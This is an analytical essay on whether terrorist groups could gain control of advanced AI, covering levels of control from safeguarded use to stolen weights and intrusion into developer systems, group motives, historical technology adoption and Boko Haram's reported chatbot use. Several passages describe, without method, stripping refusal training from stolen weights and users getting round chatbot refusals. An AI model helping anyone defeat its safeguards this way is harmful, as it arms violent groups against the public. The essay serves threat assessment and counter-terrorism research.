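# Could terrorists take control of advanced AI? Routes, requirements and plausibility

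## What it would mean for terrorists to control an AI system

Terrorists would control an advanced AI system if a violent group obtained one, or gained enough influence over one to use it for its own ends. This scenario ranges from a man with a chatbot subscription asking for help with a manifesto to a movement with its own data centre directing software that does the work of hundreds of engineers. Most of the writing on the subject is about future possibilities. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a concept note from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, divides the research into theoretical work that tries to anticipate misuse and newer experiments in which researchers draw harmful output from AI tools under controlled conditions. Both kinds of research provide much more information about what might happen than about what terrorist groups have done.

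### Violent non-state actors

Cook and colleagues define terrorism as the unlawful use or threat of violence, outside regular warfare and typically against civilians, for political, ideological, religious or other objectives. The violence is meant to create fear and send a message to people beyond the immediate victims. Under this definition anyone can commit terrorism, and governments have done so. In international relations, "violent non-state actor" commonly means any group or individual wholly or partly independent of governments that uses or threatens violence to achieve its goals, including drug cartels and some private military companies. From here on, the term covers only actors with political, religious or ideological goals, because these are the ones relevant to terrorism. It includes terrorist groups, insurgents who hold territory, and lone attackers. It excludes intelligence services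 because they belong to a state. A group that a government pays or arms still counts, though some of its resources then belong to its sponsor.

Terrorists differ widely in their resources and in how easily they can be found. A lone attacker has only his own skills and savings, but no accomplices who might inform on him. An underground cell has several people, perhaps including a specialist, but every purchase, recruit and message risks exposing it, so it cannot easily fill a building with expensive equipment and run it for a year. A movement that governs territory can levy taxes, requisition buildings and appeal openly for engineers, as the Islamic State did after it took Mosul in 2014, although its enemies know where to find it. A claim that "terrorists" could run a stolen AI model might therefore hold for such a movement and be absurd for a lone attacker.

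### Models, weights and safeguards

An advanced AI model is a very large network of simple computing units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units, and they hold everything the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers train such models. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

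Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without paying to train it again, which is why the weights are worth stealing.

Running a trained model to get answers or actions is inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, still needs serious hardware to produce it. (The label moves quickly. In late November 2026 the newest candidates were OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon, both of which Zvi, in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter on AI, still had to review properly.)

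The public usually uses AI models through systems that developers build around them. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is an AI system that works towards a user's goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that stop people from using a model for harm. A model's trained tendency to refuse requests for help with an attack is stored in its weights, so a thief who copies the weights copies that tendency too, but he can remove it with further training. Filters on questions and answers, staff who watch for suspicious use, and checks on who opens an account are part of the developer's own service and do not come with the stolen copy.

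The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through an account, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Bengio and colleagues say that publication has real benefits, above all for researchers and for poorer countries that could never afford to train such models. They also say that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model far more easily, and that nobody can recall it once it is published. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but a determined user will find another. They estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that is right, a group can get a model close to the best of a year ago for free, without theft or deception.

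### Five levels of control

Bengio and colleagues also describe a spectrum of access in seven steps, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their code and training data and no restrictions. The steps are based on how much access a developer chooses to give. Terrorists may get access without the developer's permission, so it is more useful here to divide control into five levels based on what the holder can do with the system.

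The lowest level of control is use under safeguards. The terrorist is a customer who can ask questions, translate leaflets or give an agent a task, within the limits the developer sets. The developer can refuse his requests, record them and quickly close his account. This is control only in a loose sense, though it is how almost everyone uses AI.

The next form of control is use without safeguards. Terrorists get a model to help with things it would normally refuse, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by paying someone for access to an altered model. But the model still runs on someone else's machines, so a developer who notices can fix the gap and ban the user, and police can seize a criminal reseller's servers.

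The third level is possession of the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but those of a closed model have to be stolen or leaked. The holder can run the model in private, retrain it and pass copies to allies, and no company can shut it down remotely. Police or soldiers can still seize the machines it runs on, but that doesn't remove copies stored in other countries. Someone who steals a model also doesn't get the better ones its developer goes on to build.

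The next level up is control of the developer's running systems. An intruder or a disloyal employee at this level can direct the models on the developer's own chips and potentially reach its customers' computers. No violent group could buy that much computing power. But the machines are on the premises of the developer or its cloud provider, and either can revoke the intruder's credentials or shut the machines down. Each level therefore gives more power than the one below it, but not more lasting control. A thief may keep a stolen copy for good, whereas an intruder in the developer's systems has control only until somebody notices and manages to cut it off.

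The highest level is the ability to train a better model. A group with this ability would no longer depend on what it could take from others. To end that ability, a government would have to seize or destroy the data centre, or cut off its chips and electricity. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities, requires an existing model, so Bengio and colleagues rule it out as a direct means of advancing the frontier.

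The closest evidence on whether a stolen model could do AI research for its captors comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up the company's work. It found that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration and human researchers still in charge, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, interpreted the findings to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic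 redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, so outsiders can check little of this. Taken at face value, the findings suggest that a stolen model would not lift a group to the highest level today. They also suggest that this barrier is getting lower, but they come from a company that already has the chips and the researchers.

### Why AGI changes the question

People who ask whether terrorists could seize advanced AI often have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Cook and colleagues define AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, while The Indian Express describes it as a hypothetical level at which machines outperform humans on most tasks. A system could meet one definition but not the other, and researchers disagree about whether any existing system is AGI.

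The important measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the tools they had before. A model that assists people gives uplift to those who can already use its help. Somebody has to frame the question, notice when the answer is wrong and act on it when it is right, and a group without that person gains less than the model's test scores would suggest. A system that could do the work of a whole team would make up for the skills the group lacks, replacing the programmers and planners that a small secret organisation struggles to recruit. Unlike human recruits, it would not back out or inform the police. The group would still be limited by money, hardware and physical labour, and by opposition from governments, which would presumably have more of these systems.

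Frontier agents in late 2026 are still closer to the assistant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Benchmarks give higher figures. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 completes software tasks about 12 hours long half the time, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such charts badly overstate what agents manage in messy real work. Agents' judgement also lags. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the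 evaluations useful.

### The chain of conditions

For a violent group to get something decisive out of an AI system, five things have to go its way.

1. Motive: the group wants this kind of control enough to spend people and money on it, when it could spend them on weapons and methods it already knows.
2. Access: it reaches one of the levels of control over a system capable enough to be worth the trouble.
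3. Ability to run the system: it has the hardware, electricity and skill for inference, or somebody else provides them.
4. Time: it keeps the system working long enough to finish what it started, before a developer, a cloud provider or the police cut it off.
5. Effect: the system lets it do something that it could not have done otherwise, and on a scale that matters.

Terrorists would control an AI system only if every condition were met, so this outcome can be no more likely than the least likely condition. News of a theft, or of a propaganda channel that praises AI, establishes at most one of the conditions.

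Suppose a sympathiser inside an AI company passes a copy of a frontier model's weights to a cell of six people in a European city. The cell now has access to one of the best models in the world, and nobody can delete its copy remotely. But no computer in their flat can load the model. The machines that could would cost more than the cell has ever raised and draw more power than the flat's wiring can carry. Renting such machines would require a contract and leave a payment trail, and the developer has discovered the leak and already warned the provider. The member they rely on for technical work is a web developer. The police arrive after five weeks, before the cell has managed to run the model.

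An AI agent could do some of the work of the engineer a small cell lacks, but it could not supply the missing chips. OpenAI reports that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. These figures are a rough guide, and because a leading company's needs are surely harder to meet than a small cell's, the 25% figure probably understates how much an agent could help the cell.

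The conditions also trade off against each other, so it is hard to name one that is the main obstacle for every group. If a cell uses an ordinary account, the developer runs the model for it but can cut it off at any moment. If the cell settles for a small open-weight model that fits on a good desktop computer, it gets access, operation and unlimited time. Effect is then the uncertain condition, because a weaker model that everyone else also has may not let the cell do anything new. Greater capability would ease some of these constraints, but a stolen AGI could not help with its own installation until somebody had got it running.

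## Which violent groups would want such control

Most violent groups would use a chatbot to write leaflets, but far fewer have a reason to steal a frontier model or take over a developer's computers. What a group would gain from such a system depends on its goal, which may range from changing one country's laws to killing everyone on Earth.

### Groups with limited aims

A group that wants independence for a province or a ban on abortion uses violence to bargain. It needs the government to survive so that it can grant the concession, and it needs supporters who will still accept the group afterwards. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, note that people fighting over domestic abortion policy have no reason to sabotage the world's defences against catastrophe. Groups with such limited aims also have little reason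 to seize an advanced AI. A commercial chatbot or a downloaded model can already translate their statements and draft their appeals, and stealing a frontier model would make enemies of governments that had no part in their dispute.

Separatists could be an exception. A system that could switch off a country's electricity would give them a great deal to bargain with, and some might prefer blackouts to bombs because blackouts would lose them less sympathy. But they would then need only one kind of attack, and paying criminals to carry it out might well be easier than running a captured AI. Many groups may not want even that. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, suggests that terrorists in the worst-affected parts of the world may find present conditions good enough for their aims and see no need to change their technology.

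### Groups that want to rule

A movement that wants to govern has much more use for a powerful AI system than one that doesn't, because it needs administrators, engineers, spies and military planners and rarely has enough of them. If the movement already holds territory, it also has somewhere to house the computers.

Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss would-be rulers separately, because some scholars count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity would survive but never reach its potential. If it counts, they say, the possible perpetrators also include any leader of a far-right or far-left group who would take over the world if he thought he could. Such a leader might release an artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI that does every cognitive task better than a human can, because he believed it shared his ideology. He would want people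 left alive to rule, so he would need the system to be loyal as well as powerful, and he could be wrong about its loyalty.

Al-Qaida and the Islamic State both have such ambitions, and both have followers who write about AI. Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, studied the two movements' propaganda, guides and strategic writings for a 2026 article republished by Asia Times. She found that the two movements' affiliates and supporters both use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning, but think about it differently from each other.

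Islamic State supporters want to master AI now. After gunmen killed more than 130 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters circulated a bulletin in which an AI-generated newsreader celebrated the attack. In June 2025 the English-language magazine of the group's Afghan affiliate declared AI literacy an individual religious duty for every Muslim, a legal category in which jihadi ideologues often place defensive war. Other jihadi groups reportedly ridiculed the claim, and the magazine's publisher withdrew the religious label but kept the practical advice. Harmouch sees in this a pattern of adopting the technology first and correcting the doctrine later.

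Al-Qaida's supporters are experimenting with AI too, and an affiliated outlet published a guide to chatbots in 2024. Some supporters also ask whether AI changes the nature of war. In 2025 the pro-al-Qaida Anaziat Foundation published Arabic translations of Western strategic writing on AI and cyberwar in six consecutive instalments. A recurring idea in the series is that technology may change how people fight without deciding who wins, which suits a movement that expects to outlast its enemies over decades. The series does not reject AI, however.

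Harmouch describes no plan by the Islamic State or al-Qaida to take over an AI system, so anything about how they would approach one is inference. The Islamic State tends to favour whatever is available today and makes a visible impression. Stealing and running a frontier model would take long, quiet preparation, which is closer to al-Qaida's style, but al-Qaida's sympathisers doubt that machines decide wars. The evidence also comes largely from media outlets and supporters. The leaders might want something else, and they probably would not reveal a secret programme in a magazine. The activity researchers can observe is mostly people learning to make better use of existing AI services. DW, the German broadcaster, cites two researchers who found supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing groups swapping prompts in messaging channels.

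### Legitimacy and authenticity

Even a group with a use for AI may worry about how using it would look. Baele and Brace (2024) argue in *AI Extremism* that whether extremists adopt a technology depends on their values and on how they weigh, more or less carefully, its benefits and drawbacks. Baele and Brace identify two drawbacks of AI-made propaganda that could deter groups.

One risk of using AI is what has been called the legitimacy hazard, in which a cleric may lose his standing as an authority if followers find out that a machine wrote his rulings. The danger is greatest for groups whose members obey because they think their leaders are learned or holy, and smaller for groups whose members care little about credentials. Religious rulings on the use of AI could add to the danger. Harmouch found a version of this worry in al-Qaida-linked channels, where some posts said that relying on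 AI for religious research showed ignorance.

Authenticity depletion can also hurt that kind of group. A movement that fills its channels with synthetic posts may come to look as though no real people believe in it. Baele and Brace point to an online campaign for the preacher Muhammad Qasim, which used deepfakes of well-known Islamic scholars to endorse him as the Mahdi, the redeemer of Islamic prophecy. Its three most common hashtags drew over 540 million views on TikTok. They think the campaign lost legitimacy and authenticity in gaining this reach.

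Groups can work around both problems. Baele and Brace expect the Islamic State to have people write its doctrine and poetry and to use AI for magazines and posts for unofficial supporters' accounts. They also expect a group that is losing ground to take more risks with AI, as people facing losses tend to do. As synthetic text gets harder to recognise, a cleric who uses it is less likely to be caught, although a disloyal assistant could still expose him.

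The two deterrents Baele and Brace describe concern propaganda, and they do much less to discourage a group from taking control of an AI system. A cell that used a captured model to plan attacks would have no audience to disappoint. The risk to legitimacy would return if a movement let the AI make decisions that its members expect a commander or a scholar to make. A religious movement, for example, might struggle to justify taking orders from a machine built by an American company.

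### Groups that want the world to end

A few people want destruction for its own sake. Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might, intentionally or not, cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They drop the usual requirement that terrorists send a message, because nobody would be left to receive it after an extinction.

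Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that some individuals want to kill everyone. Among eight billion people, a few will despair and want everyone to die with them, a few will have delusions that they must end the world, and a few will reach the same conclusion from private belief systems. But one person can do much less than a group, and a group's members generally have to share the motive. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family obligation, for love or for excitement, and few of them would go along with killing everyone. A group would need an ideology that justifies it. They find three plausible candidates.

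Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can follow. It occurs at the extremes of most major religions, in cults and among some groups that expect rescue by aliens. Many believers wait for the end, but the dangerous ones think they have to bring it about themselves, as did Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

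Extreme environmentalists hold that humanity, or at least its civilisation, has to end so that the rest of nature can live. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front compares humans to a virus. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, had the less extreme aim of returning everyone to a Stone Age way of life.

Strong negative utilitarianism is the view in moral philosophy that people should minimise suffering above all else. Since the dead don't suffer, it can imply that ending all human life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

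A group's motive also limits its choice of weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of the enlightened. RISE needed a habitable planet, so a superintelligence that stripped the Earth of its resources would be useless to it. Such a system would also defeat the aims of anyone who wanted to save the forests. It would suit someone who didn't care what was left, and who could release a system but not command it.

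#### How terrorists might cause existential harm

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three pathways. The most obvious is an existential attack, which can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, terrorists use their own weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered pathogens are the only existing weapons that terrorists could even plausibly make for this purpose, though superintelligence and self-replicating nanorobots are future possibilities. In an indirect attack, terrorists get states to cause the destruction, for example by staging an attack on one nuclear power and planting evidence against its rival.

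A spoiler attack sabotages something that would have prevented a catastrophe. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a violent group's sympathiser inside NASA could disable the mission to deflect it, and everyone would die without the group attacking anyone. Removing the safeguards from a superintelligence would also be a spoiler attack.

The last pathway, systemic harm, is accidental. Terrorists with ordinary aims carry out a large attack, and the response leaves the world more exposed to some other danger. A government might ban research that it later needs, or devote so much money and attention to counterterrorism that it neglects other problems. It might also overreact in a way that leads to an AI catastrophe, even if the terrorists never used AI themselves. In one of their examples, a state hurriedly removes the safeguards from a superintelligence to hunt down a terrorist group, and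 the superintelligence itself becomes a threat.

#### How feasible they think it is

They conclude that all of these pathways are very unlikely at present. They compare the pathways by how much existential motivation each requires, how much capability it requires, and how much it depends on circumstances outside the terrorists' control. Pathways that require less capability tend to depend more on luck. A crude assassination might start a war between great powers, but only if they were already close to one. A direct attack depends less on timing, but in the near to medium term it would probably require expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one backed by a state.

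They are more tentative about superintelligence, because nobody had built one and so the immediate risk was zero. Terrorists will struggle to get one if creating it takes a huge data centre and rare skill, but may not if it takes a laptop and a cloud account. In the data-centre case, they worry most about a radicalised computer scientist who already has access. They expect safety standards to help little, because terrorists would ignore them.

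Kallenborn and Ackerman call their comparison preliminary. It dates from August 2023, before AI agents could do hours of skilled work unaided, though they did name AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

### Anti-technology extremists

Some extremists regard AI itself as the enemy. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, distinguishes three kinds of grievance behind such extremism. Material grievances are about lost jobs, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances are about technology's effect on people's sense of who they are, which can leave them feeling alienated or no longer in charge of their own lives. Existential grievances rest on the belief that technology threatens humanity, nature or civilisation. Lubrano finds these ideas among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists.

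AI could spread such grievances well beyond those circles, partly because it is often hard to say who is to blame for what an AI system does. When an algorithm rejects someone's benefits claim, its designers may have made the relevant choice months earlier, knowing nothing about the claimant. Someone who cannot tell whom to blame may attack a visible target, such as a chief executive, a councillor who voted for a data centre, or the data centre itself.

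The best-documented attack of this kind happened on 10 April 2026. The authorities say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting a gate on fire. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that he was carrying a document that named technology leaders, advocated violence and warned of humanity's extinction through AI.

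The federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, but neither the allegations nor the political motive has been proven. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that included attempted murder, and his public defender blamed a mental health crisis, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The case had not reached trial in July, when a judge set the date of a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

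Of two shootings that month, only the first seems to belong on the same list. Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre in his district, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a passing car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, and The Advocate reports no sign that they cared about AI.

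Fear of AI is far more common than violence over it. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of advanced AI, said Moreno-Gama had posted about 34 messages on its forum, none of which explicitly called for violence. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, both condemned the attack.

Extremists of this sort have reason to attack AI companies but very little reason to capture their products. Someone who thinks advanced AI will kill everyone doesn't want to control one. He might want to break into a developer's systems to wreck them, which would require access but not the ability to run a model afterwards. A follower of Kaczynski who wanted civilisation to collapse could conceivably decide to use AI to bring it down, but he would have to rely on the technology he hated most to stop after the collapse.

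### Are the most willing the least able?

Kallenborn and Ackerman say that terrorists' ambition to destroy humanity has historically far exceeded their capability. People often draw the comforting conclusion from such records that the actors who would do the most harm are the least able to do it.

When the aim is to end humanity, the rule fits the known cases. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. A plausible reason for the rule is that organisations grow large by promising their supporters something, and it's hard to build a mass movement on the promise that they will all die. The Islamic State had thousands of fighters at its height, but it wanted to rule people rather than end humanity.

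The rule is much weaker for mass killing short of extinction. Al-Qaida was both willing and able to kill nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. Aum also counts against the rule, because it shows that an apocalyptic group can recruit skilled people. Baele and Brace call it an outlier and attribute its persistence to an unusual worldview combined with highly trained recruits. That explanation is fair, but the combination could recur. There are also very few cases to study, and Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts may not resemble the one that succeeds.

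The most serious objection is that capable AI could remove the reason the rule has held. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would end the world if they could. That is about 800 people, scattered and mostly unknown to each other. Any of them who looks for accomplices will mostly horrify the people they approach, and some of those people will call the police. Much of the protection in Kallenborn and Ackerman's account comes from this need for like-minded helpers. An AI that could do the work of a team would remove that need.

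When Wells reviewed the public record in September 2025, he found no case in which generative AI had given terrorists a capability that would have been difficult to get by other means. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that a University of Cambridge study has since found factions of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, using AI at every stage of military activity. But Boko Haram already had fighters and weapons. Baele (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the technology strengthens both extremists and strong states.

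An AI system also can't help steal or install itself, so the people who would gain the most from a team of AIs are badly placed to capture one. The rule therefore becomes less reliable as control gets easier to obtain, and is least reliable where a single person can get useful help from an ordinary account or a free download.

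## How terrorist groups have taken up new technology

Terrorist groups have mostly kept to weapons they know. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of all terrorist attacks in the last decade. These weapons are cheap and usually work. A new weapon that fails can embarrass the group and waste money it can't replace, and testing one gives the police more chances to notice the group. Groups therefore tend to wait until companies or armies have proven a technology before finding their own use for it.

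Capturing a frontier model would be much less familiar to terrorist groups. The closest precedent is probably Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to build weapons that only states had built before.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in 1984. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed more in Russia. It ran businesses and took its members' savings, and estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. People with university training in chemistry, virology and physics worked on its weapons. Japan recognised Aum as a religion in 1989, which made the police slow to investigate it and gave it about five years of relative privacy.

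Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. From 1990 the group tried several times to spread botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, and in 1993 it released anthrax from the roof of its own building. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The anthrax turned out to be a harmless strain.

Aum's chemists did better than its biologists. They made sarin and used it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. But the plant that Aum built near Mount Fuji to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly made an impure batch and released it on five subway trains in Tokyo. Thirteen people died and more than 5,000 others sought medical treatment. The police raided Aum's premises two days later. CSIS credits the group with "limited weaponization", which is a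 fair description of its chemical work but overstates what it achieved with biological weapons.

Aum spent a lot of money and got little for it, partly because of how the work was managed. Asahara gave it to people he trusted, who were often young and had never run anything like it, and secrecy kept them from asking outsiders for help. The group also lacked enough tacit knowledge, the kind that comes from doing the work, getting it wrong and trying again. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's study of how the Islamic State innovates, describes the terrorism researcher Brian Jackson's distinction between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which can be written in a manual. Aum could buy books and equipment, but it had to develop the practical skill itself, and it ran out of time.

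Aum met most of the conditions for success and still fell far short of the effect it wanted, which is a reason for caution about assuming that a rich group with a few computer scientists could make good use of a stolen model. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty. Software engineers publish far more of what they know than makers of nerve agents do, and a failed attempt to start a model carries no risk of poisoning, so a group with the right machines could try again the next day.

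### Drones and car bombs

The Islamic State had much more success with drones, largely because it started with a working product that others had developed. It first used drones to film its attacks for propaganda. It then used them to drop explosives, as what Broekaert and Clarke call "flying artillery", and to observe targets during artillery fire and car bombings. Broekaert and Clarke cite other researchers who regard the group's ability to do this without a state sponsor as a sign of real technical skill.

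Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases in how terrorist groups usually adopt a new technology. Early attempts often fail. The group then refines its tactics while manufacturers improve the product. A breakthrough follows, and effective use rises sharply. Finally, governments develop countermeasures and the group has to adapt again. An unimpressive first attempt is therefore weak evidence that a technology will stay harmless.

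Terrorist groups can also lose technical skills. In the mid-2010s, the Islamic State's engineers in Iraq and Syria made increasingly lethal vehicle bombs by trial and error. Quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers had been killed. The group still controlled some workshops and presumably still had instructions, but it had lost the people who knew how to do the work. An AI adviser could preserve some of that knowledge after the engineers died.

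Other groups have found different uses for drones. Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan, used one in 2023 to drop a member into Punjab, according to CSIS. In all these cases, the groups adapted products that anyone can buy. The Islamic State did not need to capture or run a drone factory, so its record is much better evidence of how terrorists might use a commercial chatbot than of whether they could take a frontier model from its developer.

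### Cyberterrorism

Experts and politicians have long expected terrorists to carry out destructive cyberattacks. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that terror might come from "a few key strokes on the computer". Terrorists constantly use the internet for propaganda, recruitment and fundraising, but as of May 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

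Lack of skill only partly explains why terrorist groups have favored simpler attacks over cyberattacks. Criminal gangs have shut down hospitals and pipelines with ransomware, so a group doesn't need to be a state to do serious damage. But the people who can do this mostly want money, and a terrorist group would have to recruit them, pay them or train its own. It would also have to prefer the effects of a cyberattack to those of simpler violence. A blackout may look like a technical fault, while a knife attack is frightening, needs little preparation and is clearly an attack. While officials worried about cyberattacks, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles and broadcast some of the attacks live.

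An outsider who wanted to steal a closed model's weights would need skills similar to those needed to attack a power company. No terrorist group has publicly shown that it has these skills, but most of the evidence on this dates from before AI systems could do much of a hacker's work. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters on the group's own chat server trying to get chatbots to write code for cyberattacks, but could not tell whether any of it worked.

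### What makes a technology attractive to terrorists

Researchers have proposed two lists of criteria for predicting which technologies terrorists will adopt. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman published theirs in 2007 to explain how terrorists choose attack methods, drawing on the theory that crime depends heavily on opportunity. They argued that terrorists prefer methods that are multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user, a list whose initials spell MURDEROUS. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism and technology, later proposed a list of ten characteristics meant for technologies in general. According to Broekaert and Clarke, her theory also holds that these technologies usually belong to a cluster of technologies that reinforce one another.

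The two lists overlap a good deal, and their 19 criteria come down to three questions.

| Question | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what can the tool do for its user? | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| Availability: how easily can the group get it and use it? | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
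| Effect: what does using it achieve? | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

Effect includes what an attack makes people believe as well as what it destroys, because terrorists are trying to influence an audience.

A chatbot does well on capability because it can translate a speech, summarise a report and answer follow-up questions, and the user can adapt it by asking. Its main weakness is reliability, because chatbots still make things up and a novice may not notice. Chatbots do even better on availability than on capability, since many are free or cost little and anyone who can write a message can use one. However, few people are online in some countries that face severe terrorist threats. Only 13% of people in Chad used the internet in 2025, and fewer than 20% in Mozambique. A chatbot may also be less safe for the user than it seems, because the developer can read the conversation.

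The effect is usually modest. A group that can produce ten times as many posts won't get ten times as many recruits, because people mostly ignore propaganda or interpret it through what they already believe, and the group's opponents can produce more posts too. An attacker who plans with a chatbot mostly saves time on research they could have done with a search engine. Together, the two lists therefore imply that chatbots will be very widely used, with a small gain in most cases.

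A terrorist group could do more with a stolen frontier model than with a chatbot, because it could retrain the model and nobody else could read its conversations or close its account. But the model would be much harder to obtain and use. Nobody sells the weights of a closed frontier model, and stealing them would bring several governments after the thief. The files would be easy to copy, but running them is expensive and complicated, and the machines would be hard to move or hide. The effect is unknown, because no terrorist group is known to have held such a model. It could be small for a group that only wanted translations and very large for one that could put a team of AI agents to work.

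Clarke and Newman's list and Cronin's both suggest that a typical terrorist group would not take up frontier models. I trust that prediction for most groups, but researchers have not properly tested either list, and Aum fits neither well. Nerve agents were hard to get, dangerous to make and unreliable to use, yet Aum spent a fortune on them. The lists are therefore better at predicting what most groups will do than at ruling out exceptions. The prediction also depends on current prices. If a model as good as today's best could run on a cheap computer, most of the objections under availability would disappear.

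Groups also choose tools based on what they believe the tools can do. Psychologists and designers use the term "false affordance" for a use that a thing only seems to offer. A group could spend years trying to steal a model because its leader overestimated what AI can do. It might gain nothing and still cause a great deal of harm in the process.

### What former members of Boko Haram described

The best evidence about how a terrorist organisation uses AI internally comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who had studied Boko Haram for almost a decade. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of both main factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included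 mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

They described AI as a general adviser for the war. Before an attack, members used chatbots to identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones and improve explosives. During operations they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. When the army dug trenches around its bases to stop attacks by motorcycle, ISWAP consulted AI about jumping them. One former fighter said that the group used to send 200 men on an attack and had lost 60 of them, and that the group had learned from AI that sending 20 was sometimes better.

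ASIS International reports that both factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the tools, so they passed questions to a commander or the team, who sent back the answers. Foreign jihadists, some linked to the Islamic State, supplied laptops and taught selected commanders how to use the tools. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The systems sometimes refused to help with weapons or attacks, but former members said that trained users could often get round the refusals.

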